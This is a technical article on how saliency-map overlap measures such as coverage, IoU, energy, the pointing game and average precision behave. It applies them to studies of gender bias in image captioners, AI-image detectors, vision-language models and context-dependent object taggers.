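Katzman and colleagues measure coverage, the share of an object's bounding box that overlaps the most salient region. Coverage is a slightly odd choice for finding contextual bias, because it ignores everything outside the box. If the salient region covers the woman, the board and half the mountain, coverage of the woman's box is 100 percent. Low coverage isn't necessarily a sign of bias either. If a tagger relied only on the woman's face, which filled a tenth of the box, coverage would be about 10 percent. Precision and energy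 are better suited to checking whether the board contributed to "man", since both fall when the map spreads beyond the woman.

Neither coverage nor precision means much alone. Lowering the threshold until the whole photo is salient brings coverage to 100 percent, and if the map's peak is in the box, raising the threshold far enough brings precision to 100 percent. IoU penalises both extremes, as a little algebra shows:

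$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{coverage}} + \frac{1}{\text{precision}} - 1$$

IoU is therefore never higher than the lower of the two. But a low IoU is ambiguous. If the box has 20 cells, the IoU is 10 percent both for a salient region of 2 cells inside the box, which covers only a small part of the woman, and for a region of 90 cells with 10 inside the box, which covers nearly the whole image.

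### A worked example

Divide the photo into a grid of 10×10 cells, with a box of 20 cells around the woman. The "man" map has these values:

| Value of the cell | Cells inside the box | Cells outside the box |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 65 |

The highest cell is inside the box, so this counts as a hit in the pointing game. The values inside the box add up to 57 and those outside to 36, so the energy inside the box is 57/93 of the total, or 61 percent.

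The other measures depend on the threshold. At half the maximum, cells of 4 or more are salient, which gives 9 inside the box and 3 outside. At a quarter of the maximum, cells of 2 or more are salient, which gives 15 inside and 15 outside.

If one of the cells over the board rises from 4 to 9 and nothing else changes, the map's peak is outside the box and the hit becomes a miss. Energy changes only slightly, to 57/98, or 58 percent. But half the maximum is now 4.5, so every cell with a value of 4 drops out of the salient region.

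| Measure | Original map, half the maximum | Original map, a quarter of the maximum | Changed map, half the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 9/20 (45%) | 15/20 (75%) | 1/20 (5%) |
| Precision | 9/12 (75%) | 15/30 (50%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| IoU | 9/23 (39%) | 15/35 (43%) | 1/21 (5%) |

Depending on the threshold they chose, one researcher could report that the salient region on the original map covers three quarters of the woman, and another that it covers less than half. With the threshold at half the maximum value, coverage falls from 45 percent on the original map to 5 percent on the changed map, although the values on the woman are the same in both.

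Energy needs no threshold and depends less on any one cell, but it changes with how the researcher processes the map. Squaring every value, as Google PAIR do, raises the energy inside the box from 61 to 70 percent. Setting every value below 4 to zero, which a researcher might do to make the picture cleaner, raises it to 77 percent. Neither step affects the pointing game, because the highest cell stays the highest.

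The choice of measure can change the ranking of real models too. In *SoccerLens*, Elsharkawi, Sait and colleagues (2026) examined models that label soccer clips with events such as "throw-in" or "goal". Annotators drew boxes on 2,209 frames, around the things that define each event and around others that merely accompany it. With all the boxes included, MatchVision had more energy inside them than SoccerMaster (39 percent against 37) and a higher IoU (7 percent against 3), but SoccerMaster did better in the pointing game (50 percent against 44). The pointing game uses a single pixel per frame, so it can't measure coverage, though Elsharkawi and colleagues take this result to mean that SoccerMaster's maps cover more of the relevant area.

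### Which threshold?

Papers set the threshold in different ways. Elsharkawi and colleagues use half of each frame's maximum. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, produce maps with values between 0 and 1 and apply a fixed threshold of 0.5, regardless of each map's maximum. Zhang and colleagues use a multiple of the map's mean. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, keep the highest-ranked 20 percent of the map.

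These rules can give very different salient regions. For locating objects in ImageNet photos, Zhang and colleagues found that a threshold of 1.5 times the mean worked best for plain excitation backpropagation and 5 times the mean for input gradients. On the original grid, which has a mean of 0.93, coverage is 15/20 at 1.5 times the mean and 1/20 at 5 times the mean. A threshold based on the mean is steadier than one based on the maximum. When the cell over the board rises to 9, coverage at 1.5 times the mean stays at 15/20, while coverage at a quarter of the maximum drops from 15/20 to 9/20.

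Taking the top 20 percent fixes the size of the salient region, here at 20 cells. Since the box also has 20 cells, coverage and precision are equal. The drawback on this grid is a tie at the cutoff. Twelve cells have a value of 4 or more, so the other eight must come from eighteen cells that all have a value of 2, six of which are inside the box. Depending on how the software breaks the tie, coverage can be anything from 9/20 to 15/20.

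Zhang and colleagues chose their multiples by trying values from 0 to 10 on separate images and keeping the one that located objects best. This is reasonable for finding objects but close to circular for examining a tagger, because it picks the threshold at which the map best matches the box and so favours the conclusion that the tagger relied on the object. It seems safer to fix the rule before looking at the results and to use the same rule for photos of women and photos of men.

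When they test localisation, Zhang and colleagues and Dabkowski and Gal also draw the tightest rectangle around the whole salient region. They count a success if the rectangle's IoU with a true box is high enough, and the usual cut-off is 0.5. With this extra step, stray cells can lower the IoU much more. If faint patches of sky and snow in opposite corners both pass the threshold, the rectangle covers the entire photo. On the grid, its IoU with the woman's box would be 20/100, however well the rest of the map fitted her.

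### Using every threshold

A researcher can avoid choosing a threshold by using all of them. Start at the map's maximum, lower the threshold one value at a time, and record coverage and precision at each step. On the original grid this gives:

| Threshold | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 100% |
| 4 | 45% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 57% |
| 0 | 100% | 20% |

Average precision reduces the table to one number. It weights the precision at each step by the coverage gained there:

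$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (C_n - C_{n-1})\,P_n$$

where $C_n$ and $P_n$ are the coverage and precision at step $n$, and $C_0$ is zero. For the grid it is 0.05 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.57, or about 0.64. A random map would average roughly 0.20, the box's share of the photo. Raising the cell over the board to 9 lowers the average precision only to 0.62. Squaring the map leaves it unchanged, because only the order of the cells matters.

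That also means that faint values affect the score more than they perhaps should. The five cells with a value of 1 contribute 0.14 of the 0.64, more than a fifth, even though they hold only about 5 percent of the map's energy. This happens because most of the background is exactly zero. If a little noise raised the background above 1, the score would fall noticeably, though the map would look almost the same.

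### Small objects, loose boxes and groups of people

All of these scores depend on how much of the photo the box fills. An uninformative map, with the same value everywhere, has 20 percent of its energy inside a 20-cell box, so 61 percent is about three times that map's score. If the woman's box filled 60 percent of the photo, 61 percent would be about the same as the uninformative map's score.

This can produce a false difference between groups. Suppose that in some collection, men's boxes fill 30 percent of the photo on average and women's fill 20 percent, perhaps because photographers framed them differently. Even maps that contained no information would then have more energy on men than on women. A researcher would have to compare each group with its own baseline.

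A coarse map can't closely fit a small object. Suppose a Grad-CAM cell covers 80×80 pixels of the photo and a glove measures 40×40. If the salient region is the one cell that contains the glove, precision and IoU are both 25 percent, and no salient region made of whole cells can do better. Zhang and colleagues allowed for coarse maps by extending every target by 15 pixels on each side. For a 30×30 target, that quadruples the area that counts as a hit.

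A box also gives credit for value on the background inside it, which is why *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), a comparison of methods for making saliency maps, uses masks instead. Switching from a box to a mask can lower some scores and raise others. Suppose the woman fills only 12 of the box's 20 cells, the eight cells of 4 and four of the cells of 1. Suppose also that the peak of 8 lies on snow between her arm and the board. With the mask, the pointing game scores a miss and energy drops from 61 to 39 percent. But IoU rises from 39 to 50 percent, and coverage at half the maximum rises from 45 to 67 percent because the mask leaves out background cells that the salient region did not reach.

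When an image shows several objects of the same kind, the researcher has to decide which ones count. In the pointing game, a hit on any of them is enough, so a crowd is easier to hit than one person. Dabkowski and Gal also accept a match with any true box, while Elsharkawi and colleagues combine the boxes into one area. With three snowboarders of equal size, a map that fits one of them perfectly would have a coverage of 33 percent and a precision of 100 percent under the combined method. If the tag is "man" and the photo shows a man and a woman, combining their boxes would be a mistake, because the map would get the same score on either person.

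### When the highest point is not a point

Some methods give the same value to a whole patch of the photo, so many pixels tie for the highest value. *Playing the Network Backward* measured how much these ties affect results in the pointing game. One of its methods, KernelSHAP, divides a photo into about 80 irregular patches, hides many combinations of them and estimates one value for each patch. The highest patch typically contained about 1,000 pixels, and the software counted a hit if any of those pixels lay on the object.

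On a vision transformer, KernelSHAP had the highest score in the game, 0.961. When the researchers kept the same network and maps but broke ties by drawing one pixel at random from the highest patch, its score fell to 0.833. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the network's output score back through its layers much as excitation backpropagation does, scored 0.873 under both rules. KernelSHAP's lead therefore came from the rule for ties. The researchers then averaged every map over squares of 16×16 pixels to put all the methods on the same grid. That raised the relevance method's score to 0.968, while KernelSHAP's was 0.903.

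Cells can also tie with the threshold. On the original grid, half the maximum is exactly 4. If the software counts only values > 4 rather than ≥ 4, only the cell of 8 is salient, so coverage falls from 45 to 5 percent and precision rises from 75 to 100 percent.

### Scores without a model

A control is a point, map or box made without using the model. If the control scores as well as the saliency map, the overlap is not evidence that the model relied on the object. The simplest control is a random point, whose chance of landing in the box should be about equal to the fraction of the photo that the box covers. The centre of the photo usually scores higher, because photographers tend to put their subject there.

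Zhang and colleagues included pointing at the centre of every photo as a baseline for the pointing game. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photos, this succeeded 69.5 percent of the time. Their contrastive maps reached 85.1 percent with the best network, but layer-wise relevance propagation on another network scored 68.1 percent, slightly below the baseline. On COCO, where the objects are often smaller and the targets were masks instead of boxes, the centre scored 27.7 percent and the contrastive maps 53.8 percent.

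They also reported results on a harder subset, in which objects of the named category fill less than a quarter of the photo and something from another category is present. On PASCAL VOC, the centre's score drops to 42.6 percent on this subset, while the contrastive maps reach 72.3. Their lead over the centre grows from 16 points on the full set to 30 on the harder one.

Dabkowski and Gal compared boxes drawn from saliency maps with a simple control, a rectangle in the middle of the photo that covered half its area. On ImageNet photos, this rectangle failed to match the true box closely enough 46.3 percent of the time. Two published methods had higher error rates, CAM at 48.1 percent and layer-wise relevance propagation at 57.8 percent. Dabkowski and Gal's own method, which trains a second network to draw the maps, had an error rate of 36.9 percent. It improved on the rectangle by 9.4 percentage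 points, a smaller margin than its improvement over either published method.

They also tried a box around the entire photo, which was wrong 59.7 percent of the time. It was right for about four photos in ten because the object filled more than half the frame. Zhang and colleagues' contrastive maps, which did very well in the pointing game, were hardly better on this kind of test, with an error rate of 57 percent.

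Elsharkawi and colleagues compare their soccer models with one another rather than with a central point, but one of the models, SigLIP, can serve as a rough control. It is a general-purpose model without soccer training, and it identified the event in 7.5 percent of clips, about what guessing among the 13 events would give. The highest point on its map still fell inside the boxes for the event-defining cues in 25 percent of frames, compared with 30 percent for MatchVision, which identified 62.5 percent of the events. Much of the pointing score therefore seems to have little to do with recognising the event.

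### The AI-image detectors

Kuturin and colleagues ran the most thorough test of these controls. They studied a detector that estimates whether a product-review photo is AI-generated, which online marketplaces might use to catch fraudulent refund claims. The detector computes one score from an image, as a tagger does for each tag. They wanted to know whether a saliency map could serve as evidence for the detector's result.

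An early version of the detector separated real photos from generated ones almost perfectly, but largely by recognising file formats, because the real photos were stored as WebP and the generated ones as JPEG. Kuturin and colleagues therefore saved both kinds in the same way and trained a new version. A cue like file compression is spread over the whole picture, so no bounding box can mark it.

Researchers measured overlap on 200 photos in which an AI tool had changed one area. Each photo had a mask marking the area the tool was supposed to change. The researchers made 18 maps for each photo. Three were controls: random noise, a soft blob in the centre, and an edge filter that brightens outlines. The other 15 came from saliency methods, including six of their own.

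They also tested faithfulness by blurring the areas that a map ranked highest and measuring how far the detector's score fell. A map passed if the score fell further than with the random map and the 95 percent interval for the difference lay above zero. The table shows some of the results, with an asterisk beside each map that passed.

| Map | Extra fall in score compared with the random map | Average precision | Energy inside the mask | Pointing game |
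|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise (control) | – | 0.170 | 0.168 | 0.075 |
| Centre (control) | 0.037 | 0.462 | 0.216 | 0.560 |
| Edges (control) | 0.015 | 0.380 | 0.252 | 0.650 |
| Occlusion | 0.176* | 0.256 | 0.287 | 0.605 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159* | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.420 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155* | 0.466 | 0.226 | 0.440 |
| Pooling decomposition | 0.045* | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.240 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to transformers | 0.006 | 0.112 | 0.084 | 0.098 |

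Attention rollout multiplies a transformer's attention weights across its layers. Kuturin and colleagues' own methods include the region ensemble, which combines three maps over irregular patches, and the pooling decomposition, which divides the score among the image tokens at the step where the network merges them.

The edge filter, which doesn't use the detector, scored 0.650 in the pointing game, ahead of occlusion at 0.605. With 200 photos, the gap is nine hits, which is too small to establish that edges are better than occlusion but enough to make occlusion's score unimpressive. Kuturin and colleagues attribute the controls' success to the photos, since the edits tend to be near the centre. An inserted object also adds outlines, which presumably helps the edge filter.

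RISE, which covers the photo with many random masks and averages them, weighted by the detector's score, has the highest score in the game at 0.800. But only 5 of its 200 maps had a positive value anywhere, so that score represents four hits out of five, and Kuturin and colleagues rightly do not rank it. The random map's score is also odd. Its energy suggests that a random point should hit about 17 percent of the time here, but its peak hit only 7.5 percent of the time. The noise comes from a fixed seed, so the peak may have landed in the same place, outside the box, in many photos.

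Different methods score highest on the other overlap measures. The region ensemble has the highest average precision, but its score of 0.466 is about the same as the 0.462 for the blob in the centre. Occlusion has the most energy inside the mask, and on this measure it does score higher than the edge filter, by 0.287 to 0.252.

The faithfulness results matched none of these rankings. Twelve of the seventeen maps passed the faithfulness test on the edited photos, and eight passed on a separate set of 60 fully generated images. The centre and the edge filter failed on both sets, and on the generated images, blurring the centre changed the score less than blurring random areas did. The pooling decomposition passed on both sets even though its average precision was lower than that of random noise. Evidently, a map can lie on the right area without showing what the model depends on, and the reverse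 can also happen.

The faithfulness results also have weaknesses. Occlusion makes its map by blurring patches, so it has an advantage in a test that also blurs patches. On an earlier detector, the region methods had an apparent disadvantage when the test used blur and an apparent advantage when it used an average colour instead, though neither was clearly different from zero. That detector had judged 96 of 100 edited photos to be real, and no map beat random noise on it. The maps' formulas don't explain the difference between the two detectors, so a ranking of methods on one model may not hold for another.

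Several details of the study apply to taggers as well:

- The average hides the effect of size. On 58 photos with small edits, the region ensemble beat the centre in average precision, 0.336 to 0.290. On the 8 with the largest edits, the centre won, 0.925 to 0.743.
- The masks were imperfect. For one image generator, typically about a third of the area that actually changed lay outside the mask, so a map that rested there could have been right.
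- Similar photos are not independent evidence. The full set of 368 edited photos came from only 217 scenes, and treating each scene as one observation widened the intervals by between 5 and 64 percent.
- Cleaning up a map changes its score. Removing the faint background before display raised the region ensemble's energy from 0.278 to 0.476 but lowered its average precision from 0.486 to 0.434.

The detector receives only the central square of each photo, but the scoring program had stretched the saliency map over the full frame. This mistake had a larger effect than many of the differences between methods. With the earlier detector, correcting it raised the region ensemble's pointing score on the 368 photos from 0.364 to 0.530. Many taggers crop their input in the same way, and a slightly misplaced map can make a tagger appear to rely on the snow beside a person.

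Finally, evaluators must decide how to score a map when the model gives the wrong answer. The detector detected only 75 of the 200 edits, so Kuturin and colleagues also computed scores that count every missed edit as zero. This lowered the region ensemble's average precision from 0.466 to 0.200. The equivalent for a tagger would be to count a zero whenever it fails to apply the correct tag. That score would measure how well the tagger and the map work together, but it is less useful for finding out why a tagger made a mistake, because the snowboarder tagged "man" would get a zero for "woman" wherever the map lay.

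## Do models look at the person when they write "man" or "woman"?

Burns and colleagues tested this in 2018 on captioning models that had the same design but different training. They counted a model as looking at the person if the highest point of its map for the gender word fell inside the person's mask, a test known as the pointing game. The model with ordinary training passed in 37 percent of photos with Grad-CAM and 43 percent with occlusion, while a random point fell on the person in 21 percent. Their own model, Equalizer, passed in 48 percent with Grad-CAM and 54 percent with occlusion, so even its maps peaked outside the person about half the time.

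### Photos, labels and models

The photos come from COCO, where annotators marked people but not their gender, so Burns and colleagues took the labels from each photo's five human-written captions. They labelled a photo "man" if at least one caption contained the word "man" and none contained "woman", and the reverse for "woman". The resulting set has about three "man" photos for every "woman" photo, so they also drew a test set with 500 of each.

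The baseline is Show and Tell, a standard captioning model of the time, trained further on these photos. Two simple remedies served as comparisons. One showed the model photos of women as often as photos of men during training, and the other multiplied the penalty for a wrong gender word by ten.

Equalizer adds two penalties, or losses, to the usual training. For the appearance confusion loss, the researchers fill the person's outline with the photo's average colour and penalise any difference between the probabilities of the two gender words:

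$$L_{\text{AC}} = \left|\,p(\text{woman}) - p(\text{man})\,\right|$$

If the model gives "man" 0.6 and "woman" 0.1 on a snowboarding photo without a visible snowboarder, the loss is 0.5. The confident loss applies to the original photo. If the correct word is "woman", it is roughly

$$L_{\text{Con}} = \frac{p(\text{man})}{p(\text{woman})}$$

The loss is 0.4 when the probabilities are 0.5 for "woman", 0.2 for "man" and 0.3 for "person". It is also 0.4 when they are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.93, so this term does not penalize the model for writing "person".

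### Fewer errors, mostly on women

A caption counts as an error if it gives the wrong gender, but not if it uses a neutral word such as "person". On the original mix of photos, the error rate fell from 12.83 percent for the baseline to 7.02 percent for Equalizer. On the balanced set, it fell from 19.30 to 8.10 percent.

Nearly all of the improvement was on photos of women. In the original mix, the baseline used a male word for 34 percent of them, and Equalizer did so for 13 percent. For photos of men, the error rate stayed between 4 and 5 percent, but the share given a correct male word fell from 75 to 59 percent because Equalizer used neutral words more often.

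Gender-neutral words account for only part of the drop in errors. Among captions of women that mentioned gender, 42 percent of the baseline's and 18 percent of Equalizer's gave the wrong gender. For men, the rates were 5 and 7 percent.

### Where the maps peaked

The table gives the pointing results on the balanced set, in percent, next to each model's error rate on the same photos. The saliency maps are for the gender words in human-written captions. Burns and colleagues report the same trends for captions the models wrote.

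| Model | Grad-CAM, women | Grad-CAM, men | Occlusion, women | Occlusion, men | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random point | 22.6 | 19.5 | 25.1 | 17.5 | – |
| Baseline | 39.8 | 34.3 | 45.3 | 40.4 | 19.3 |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 37.6 | 34.1 | 48.5 | 42.2 | 18.3 |
| Tenfold penalty | 43.3 | 36.4 | 54.1 | 45.5 | 16.3 |
| Appearance confusion loss only | 43.9 | 36.8 | 48.9 | 46.7 | 17.4 |
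| Confident loss only | 48.1 | 39.6 | 54.7 | 47.5 | 10.1 |
| Equalizer (both losses) | 49.9 | 45.2 | 56.3 | 51.1 | 8.1 |

With 1,000 photos, a hit rate near 40 percent has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Equalizer's lead of more than 10 points over the baseline is well outside that margin. Equal numbers lowered the overall Grad-CAM score by about 1 point and raised the overall occlusion score by 2.5 points, both within the margin.

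Every model seems to look at women more often than at men, but the random point also lands on women more often, probably because they fill more of the image. In COCO, people labelled female fill 18 percent of the image on average and people labelled male 13 percent, according to *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). After subtracting the random point's score, the baseline is 17 points above chance for women and 15 for men with Grad-CAM, but 20 for women and 23 for men with occlusion, so no consistent gender difference remains.

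A random point is also a weaker control than the centre of the photo. This affects how impressive 37 percent is, but not the comparison between models, since they all had the same photos and masks.

The model trained with the confident loss alone never received a mask, yet it achieved about two thirds of Equalizer's gain over the baseline with Grad-CAM and three quarters with occlusion. A loss that only rewards the right gender word, with no information about location, apparently moved the maps towards the person. This is the best evidence that Equalizer scores well not just because its training used the same kind of mask as the test.

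Burns and colleagues take these results as confirmation that many errors come from the wrong visual evidence. In the published figures, ranking the six models by occlusion score gives the same order as ranking them by error rate. (A later revision of the paper lowers the error rate for the appearance confusion loss alone from 17.4 to 13.9 percent, which swaps two models in the error ranking.) But these rankings compare models with one another, not the photos a model got right with the photos it got wrong. The sizes of the differences don't match well either. Between the tenfold penalty and the confident loss alone, the error rate falls by 6 points while the overall occlusion score rises by only about 1.

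A miss isn't always evidence of contextual bias. Grad-CAM's cells are coarse, so the peak for a small or thin figure can easily land just outside the mask. The hit rates probably understate how often the person mattered, but these tests can't measure by how much.

### Umbrellas, trucks and pizza

When the peak missed the person, Burns and colleagues checked which of COCO's labelled objects it had landed on. For each object and gender, they divided the number of photos whose map peaked on the object by the number of photos that contained it. Maps for women peaked more often on umbrellas, benches and suitcases, and maps for men on trucks, couches and pizza.

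The gap between the genders in how often the map peaked on an object averaged 0.12 for the baseline and 0.08 for Equalizer. A gap of 0.12 could mean, for example, that the map peaked on the umbrella in 30 percent of umbrella photos of women and 18 percent of those of men. For dining tables, the gap fell from 0.07 with the baseline to 0.03 with Equalizer. Some of these peaks may reflect the person rather than the object, since an umbrella over someone's head can share a cell of the map with the head.

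The captions themselves are better evidence that gender words had become associated with objects. Among captions that mention a person and a motorcycle, 40 percent of those written by humans use a male word, compared with 81 percent of the baseline's and 65 percent of Equalizer's.

Equalizer's effect on errors varied by object. Burns and colleagues report that the error rate on umbrella photos fell from 30 percent for the baseline to 18 percent, and on kitchen photos from 28 to 18 percent. On snowboard photos, the example in the paper's title, it rose slightly, from 7.3 to 8.1 percent, while the confident loss alone lowered it to 3.1 percent. The error rate on baseball photos also rose, from 7 to 11 percent.

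### Right for the wrong reasons

In the first of the paper's three example photos, a woman is walking a dog in the snow. The baseline and two other models write "man", and their maps peak on the dog. Equalizer's map highlights the person, whose gender is hard to make out, and the model writes "person".

The second image shows a man with an umbrella. The baseline and the model with the tenfold penalty write "woman", and their saliency maps highlight areas away from him. Equalizer and the model with only the confident loss write "man", and their maps highlight him.

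In the third image, a man is preparing food in a kitchen, and all four models correctly write "man". Only Equalizer's saliency map highlights him, so Burns and colleagues count the other three models as right for the wrong reasons.

The wrong reason in the kitchen example is not obvious. The dataset's kitchen photos show nearly as many women as men, compared with one woman for every three men overall, so a kitchen should make "man" less likely than usual. Perhaps the models defaulted to the more common word, in which case the peak of the map means little.

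A caption can be poor even when the saliency map highlights the person. In another example, Burns and colleagues show that Equalizer writes "person" although the evidence of gender is clear and the map highlights it. They suggest that the confident loss, which doesn't penalize gender-neutral words, made the model too cautious.

A hit also doesn't show which feature of the person the model used to choose the gender word. The mask includes clothes, so the map counts as a hit whether the model based "woman" on a dress, a face or long hair. Burns and colleagues note that Equalizer can use a dress to choose a gender word, which may be inappropriate for some uses.

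### Covering the person

Burns and colleagues also ran a check that needs no saliency map. They covered the people in the test photos with the average colour, as in training, and counted the gender words the models wrote. A model with no evidence about the person should write "man" and "woman" about equally often.

Equalizer wrote "man" 1.98 times as often as "woman", so about two thirds of its gender words were male even though its training penalised this imbalance. The ratio was 2.87 with only the appearance confusion loss, 3.45 with only the confident loss, and higher still for the remaining models. Men outnumbered women by about three to one in the training data, so the imbalance in most of these models' output was at least as large as in the training labels.

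Meister and colleagues found that covering the person still leaves evidence of gender in the photo, contrary to what the check assumes. They trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, to separate COCO photos labelled "female" from those labelled "male", then repeated the training and testing on altered versions of the photos. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen "female" photo a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen "male" one, and would be 50 percent with guessing.

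| What the classifier received | AUC (percent) |
|---|---|
| The whole photo | 93.4 |
| The person on a black background | 92.7 |
| The background, with the person's outline filled in | 79.6 |
| The person's white silhouette on black | 74.8 |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8 |
| A white rectangle where the person was | 58.0 |

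A filled-in outline still shows pose and perhaps hair or a skirt, which helps explain why it leaves more information than a rectangle does. But even with the rectangle, the background alone gave 70.8 percent. A simpler model that received only a list of the objects in the photo reached 75.4 percent. Skateboards and ties were among the strongest signs of "male", and hair driers and handbags were among the strongest signs of "female".

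Most surprisingly, a classifier given only a photo's average red, green and blue values scored 58.0 percent on COCO and 59.1 percent on OpenImages, another large photo collection. Meister and colleagues suspect that grass is partly responsible, because many of the men are on sports fields while many of the women appear close up. Average colour has no location, so the saliency map of a classifier that used it could not have a meaningful peak.

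These experiments measure what a network can learn when nothing better is available. They don't establish that a captioning model uses the same cues when the person is visible. The first two rows of the table suggest that it wouldn't need to, since adding the background to the person raised the AUC by less than one point. But many of the baseline's maps suggest that it relied on cues it didn't need.

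Meister and colleagues also examined a method that learns to erase gender information from photos. Of the pixels it removed, 76.8 percent were in the background. Removing pixels at random would also take most of them from the background, because it covers most of a typical photo. But the method erased about a fifth of the background, including parts that a tagger might need to recognise objects.

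They conclude that gender prediction from such photos is close to incoherent. A classifier may output "female" because the person resembles people who usually hold umbrellas. A saliency map can reveal this when its peak lies on the umbrella, but not when the classifier relies on the associated pose, because the pose is part of the person's own pixels.

### Newer vision-language models

On COCO, newer models rarely make the kind of captioning errors that Burns and colleagues found. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six vision-language models. Without examples in the prompt, the models' error rates for men and women differed by less than 2 percentage points. The 2018 baseline made errors on 34 percent of women and 4 percent of men, a gap of 30 points. The comparison is rough, because the newer test kept only photos of one person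 with a clear label. The newer models have also probably trained on COCO, because it is so widely used.

The gap between errors about women and errors about men returned when the models had to choose a pronoun for photos of two people, in phrases such as "the doctor and his/her patient". MiniCPM-o 2.6's error rate was 45 percentage points higher for women than for men, while Phi-3.5-vision's was 36 points higher for men. A low error rate in captions is therefore a poor guide to how a model chooses gender words in other tasks.

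Examples in the prompt could outweigh the photo. Xiang and colleagues put eight examples before the same pronoun task. Qwen-VL was wrong about 85.5 percent of women when the examples showed only men, and about 9.7 percent when they showed only women. A saliency map of the test photo alone would not show the cause of this difference.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, looked for such influences inside the models. They asked questions such as whether the photo contained a female nurse, swapped the gender in the question, and replaced one layer's internal values with a blend of its values for the two versions of the question. Changes to the late language layers generally affected the answer most. Because the gender cue was in the question, this doesn't mean the person in the photo mattered little.

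They then tried to reduce bias by altering six layers of one model. The layers that were most sensitive in the first test were not reliably the best ones to alter. The correlation was only 0.33, though six layers are too few to estimate it well. Still, altering one highly sensitive layer had almost no effect on bias.

There is better evidence that surroundings still affect what newer models write about people. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as "Can this person become a salesperson?" and measured the difference in how often they answered "yes" for men and for women. Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed this difference by 20 percent on average for LLaVA-OneVision. On COCO photos, slightly blurring the background changed it by 166 percent. Changing the brightness, which served as a kind of control, mostly changed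 it by less than 10 percent.

The large percentages are relative to the original gap, so they can represent changes of only a few points. If the gap was 2 points, a 166 percent change would take it to about 5 points, or to about 1 point in the other direction. Hirota and colleagues left out cases where the original gap was nearly zero. Their questions are about occupations, skills and character, so the results are more relevant to judgments about a person than to the choice between "man" and "woman".

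Conversely, the person in a photo can affect which objects a model detects. In *Images Speak Louder than Words*, Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied GLIP, a model that finds objects named in a text prompt. For each of 66 kinds of object, they measured how much the model's rate of false detections differed between photos of men and photos of women, then added up the differences. Masking the people lowered the total from 1.434 to 0.967, so the person's appearance accounted for about a third of it. The rest presumably came from other features of the photos, including any cues left by the outlines of the masks.

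*VIGNETTE* (2025) gives example heatmaps for LLaVA-1.6, a newer vision-language model. It describes them as focused on the face in pictures of running and golfing but spread into the background in pictures of chess. These are individual examples, with no hit rate to compare with the 2018 results.

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated images of workers in 15 occupations and showed them to four models. The workers were faceless or obscured, so their gender was unclear. Three of the models almost always used gender-neutral words when asked to describe the person's activity. But when asked to guess "male" or "female", all four models labeled at least 88 percent of the hairdressers male, although 92 percent of American hairdressers are women.

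The researchers also compared the model's internal values for each image patch with lists of male and female words. For a kitchen scene without people, the heatmap was almost blank. When they added a man or a woman, a male or female signal appeared on that person, which is the right place by the standard of the pointing game.

Changing the colour of one garment nevertheless changed the signal a great deal. A pink hat roughly halved the male signal for construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female signal for nurses compared with blue ones. These results quantify the 2018 caveat about dresses, since the evidence was on the person but reflected a stereotype about clothes.

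A heatmap taken from a model's middle layers could also disagree with its answer. For florists and hairdressers, the signal in those layers leaned female, but it faded or reversed in the last layers, and the models usually answered "male". Marin-Llobet and colleagues found that removing a gender direction from the middle layers made "female" answers less common, so the signal there had some influence.

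## Do taggers look at the object they name or at its usual surroundings?

Standard taggers rely on both the object and its usual surroundings. Singh and colleagues found in 2020 that a tagger recognised skis, skateboards and other objects much better when their usual companion was also in the photo. They then trained one tagger to keep its saliency maps off the companion and another that could still use the companion, and the second did better on their main test.

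The original study began with the shortage of photos in which certain objects appear alone, such as skis without a person. In *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the whole study from scratch and found a small error in the original count of ski photos. The training set has 2,209 ski photos, 2,180 with a person and 29 without.

### The bias ratio

Singh and colleagues needed a way to find the tags that depend most on a companion. They trained a standard tagger and compared its average probability for a tag on photos with and without the companion:

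$$\text{bias}(b, z) = \frac{\text{mean } p_b \text{ on photos with } b \text{ and } z}{\text{mean } p_b \text{ on photos with } b \text{ but not } z}$$

Here $b$ is the object and $z$ is the possible companion. Suppose the tagger gives "skis" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three photos of skis with a person, and 0.5 and 0.3 on two photos of skis alone. The means are 0.8 and 0.4, so the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean the companion made no difference on average.

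For each object in COCO-Stuff, they considered companions that appear in at least 20 percent of its photos and chose the one with the highest ratio. They then kept the 20 pairs with the highest ratios. The ratios range from 1.76 for cups with dining tables to 339 for baseball gloves with people. Skis with people have a ratio of 2.28, and skateboards with people have a ratio of 7.36.

The last figure is not very meaningful. When Kim and colleagues trained their own tagger, they got 31 for the same pair. Only 19 training photos show a glove without a person, and the calculation uses a fifth of the training set, so the denominator is probably based on about four photos. The list of objects varied less, and 18 of the 20 were the same in both studies.

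Things other than reliance on the companion can also cause a high ratio. Singh and colleagues point out that skateboards photographed without riders appear from more varied angles, which may make them harder to recognise.

### Map overlap as a training loss

The first remedy uses class activation mapping (CAM), which divides a tag score among the cells of a grid. Singh and colleagues had no bounding boxes to train with, so they compared the maps of two tags with each other. On every training photo that contains both members of a pair, they multiplied the two maps cell by cell and added up the products:

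$$L_O = \sum_{i,j} M^b_{ij}\, M^c_{ij}$$

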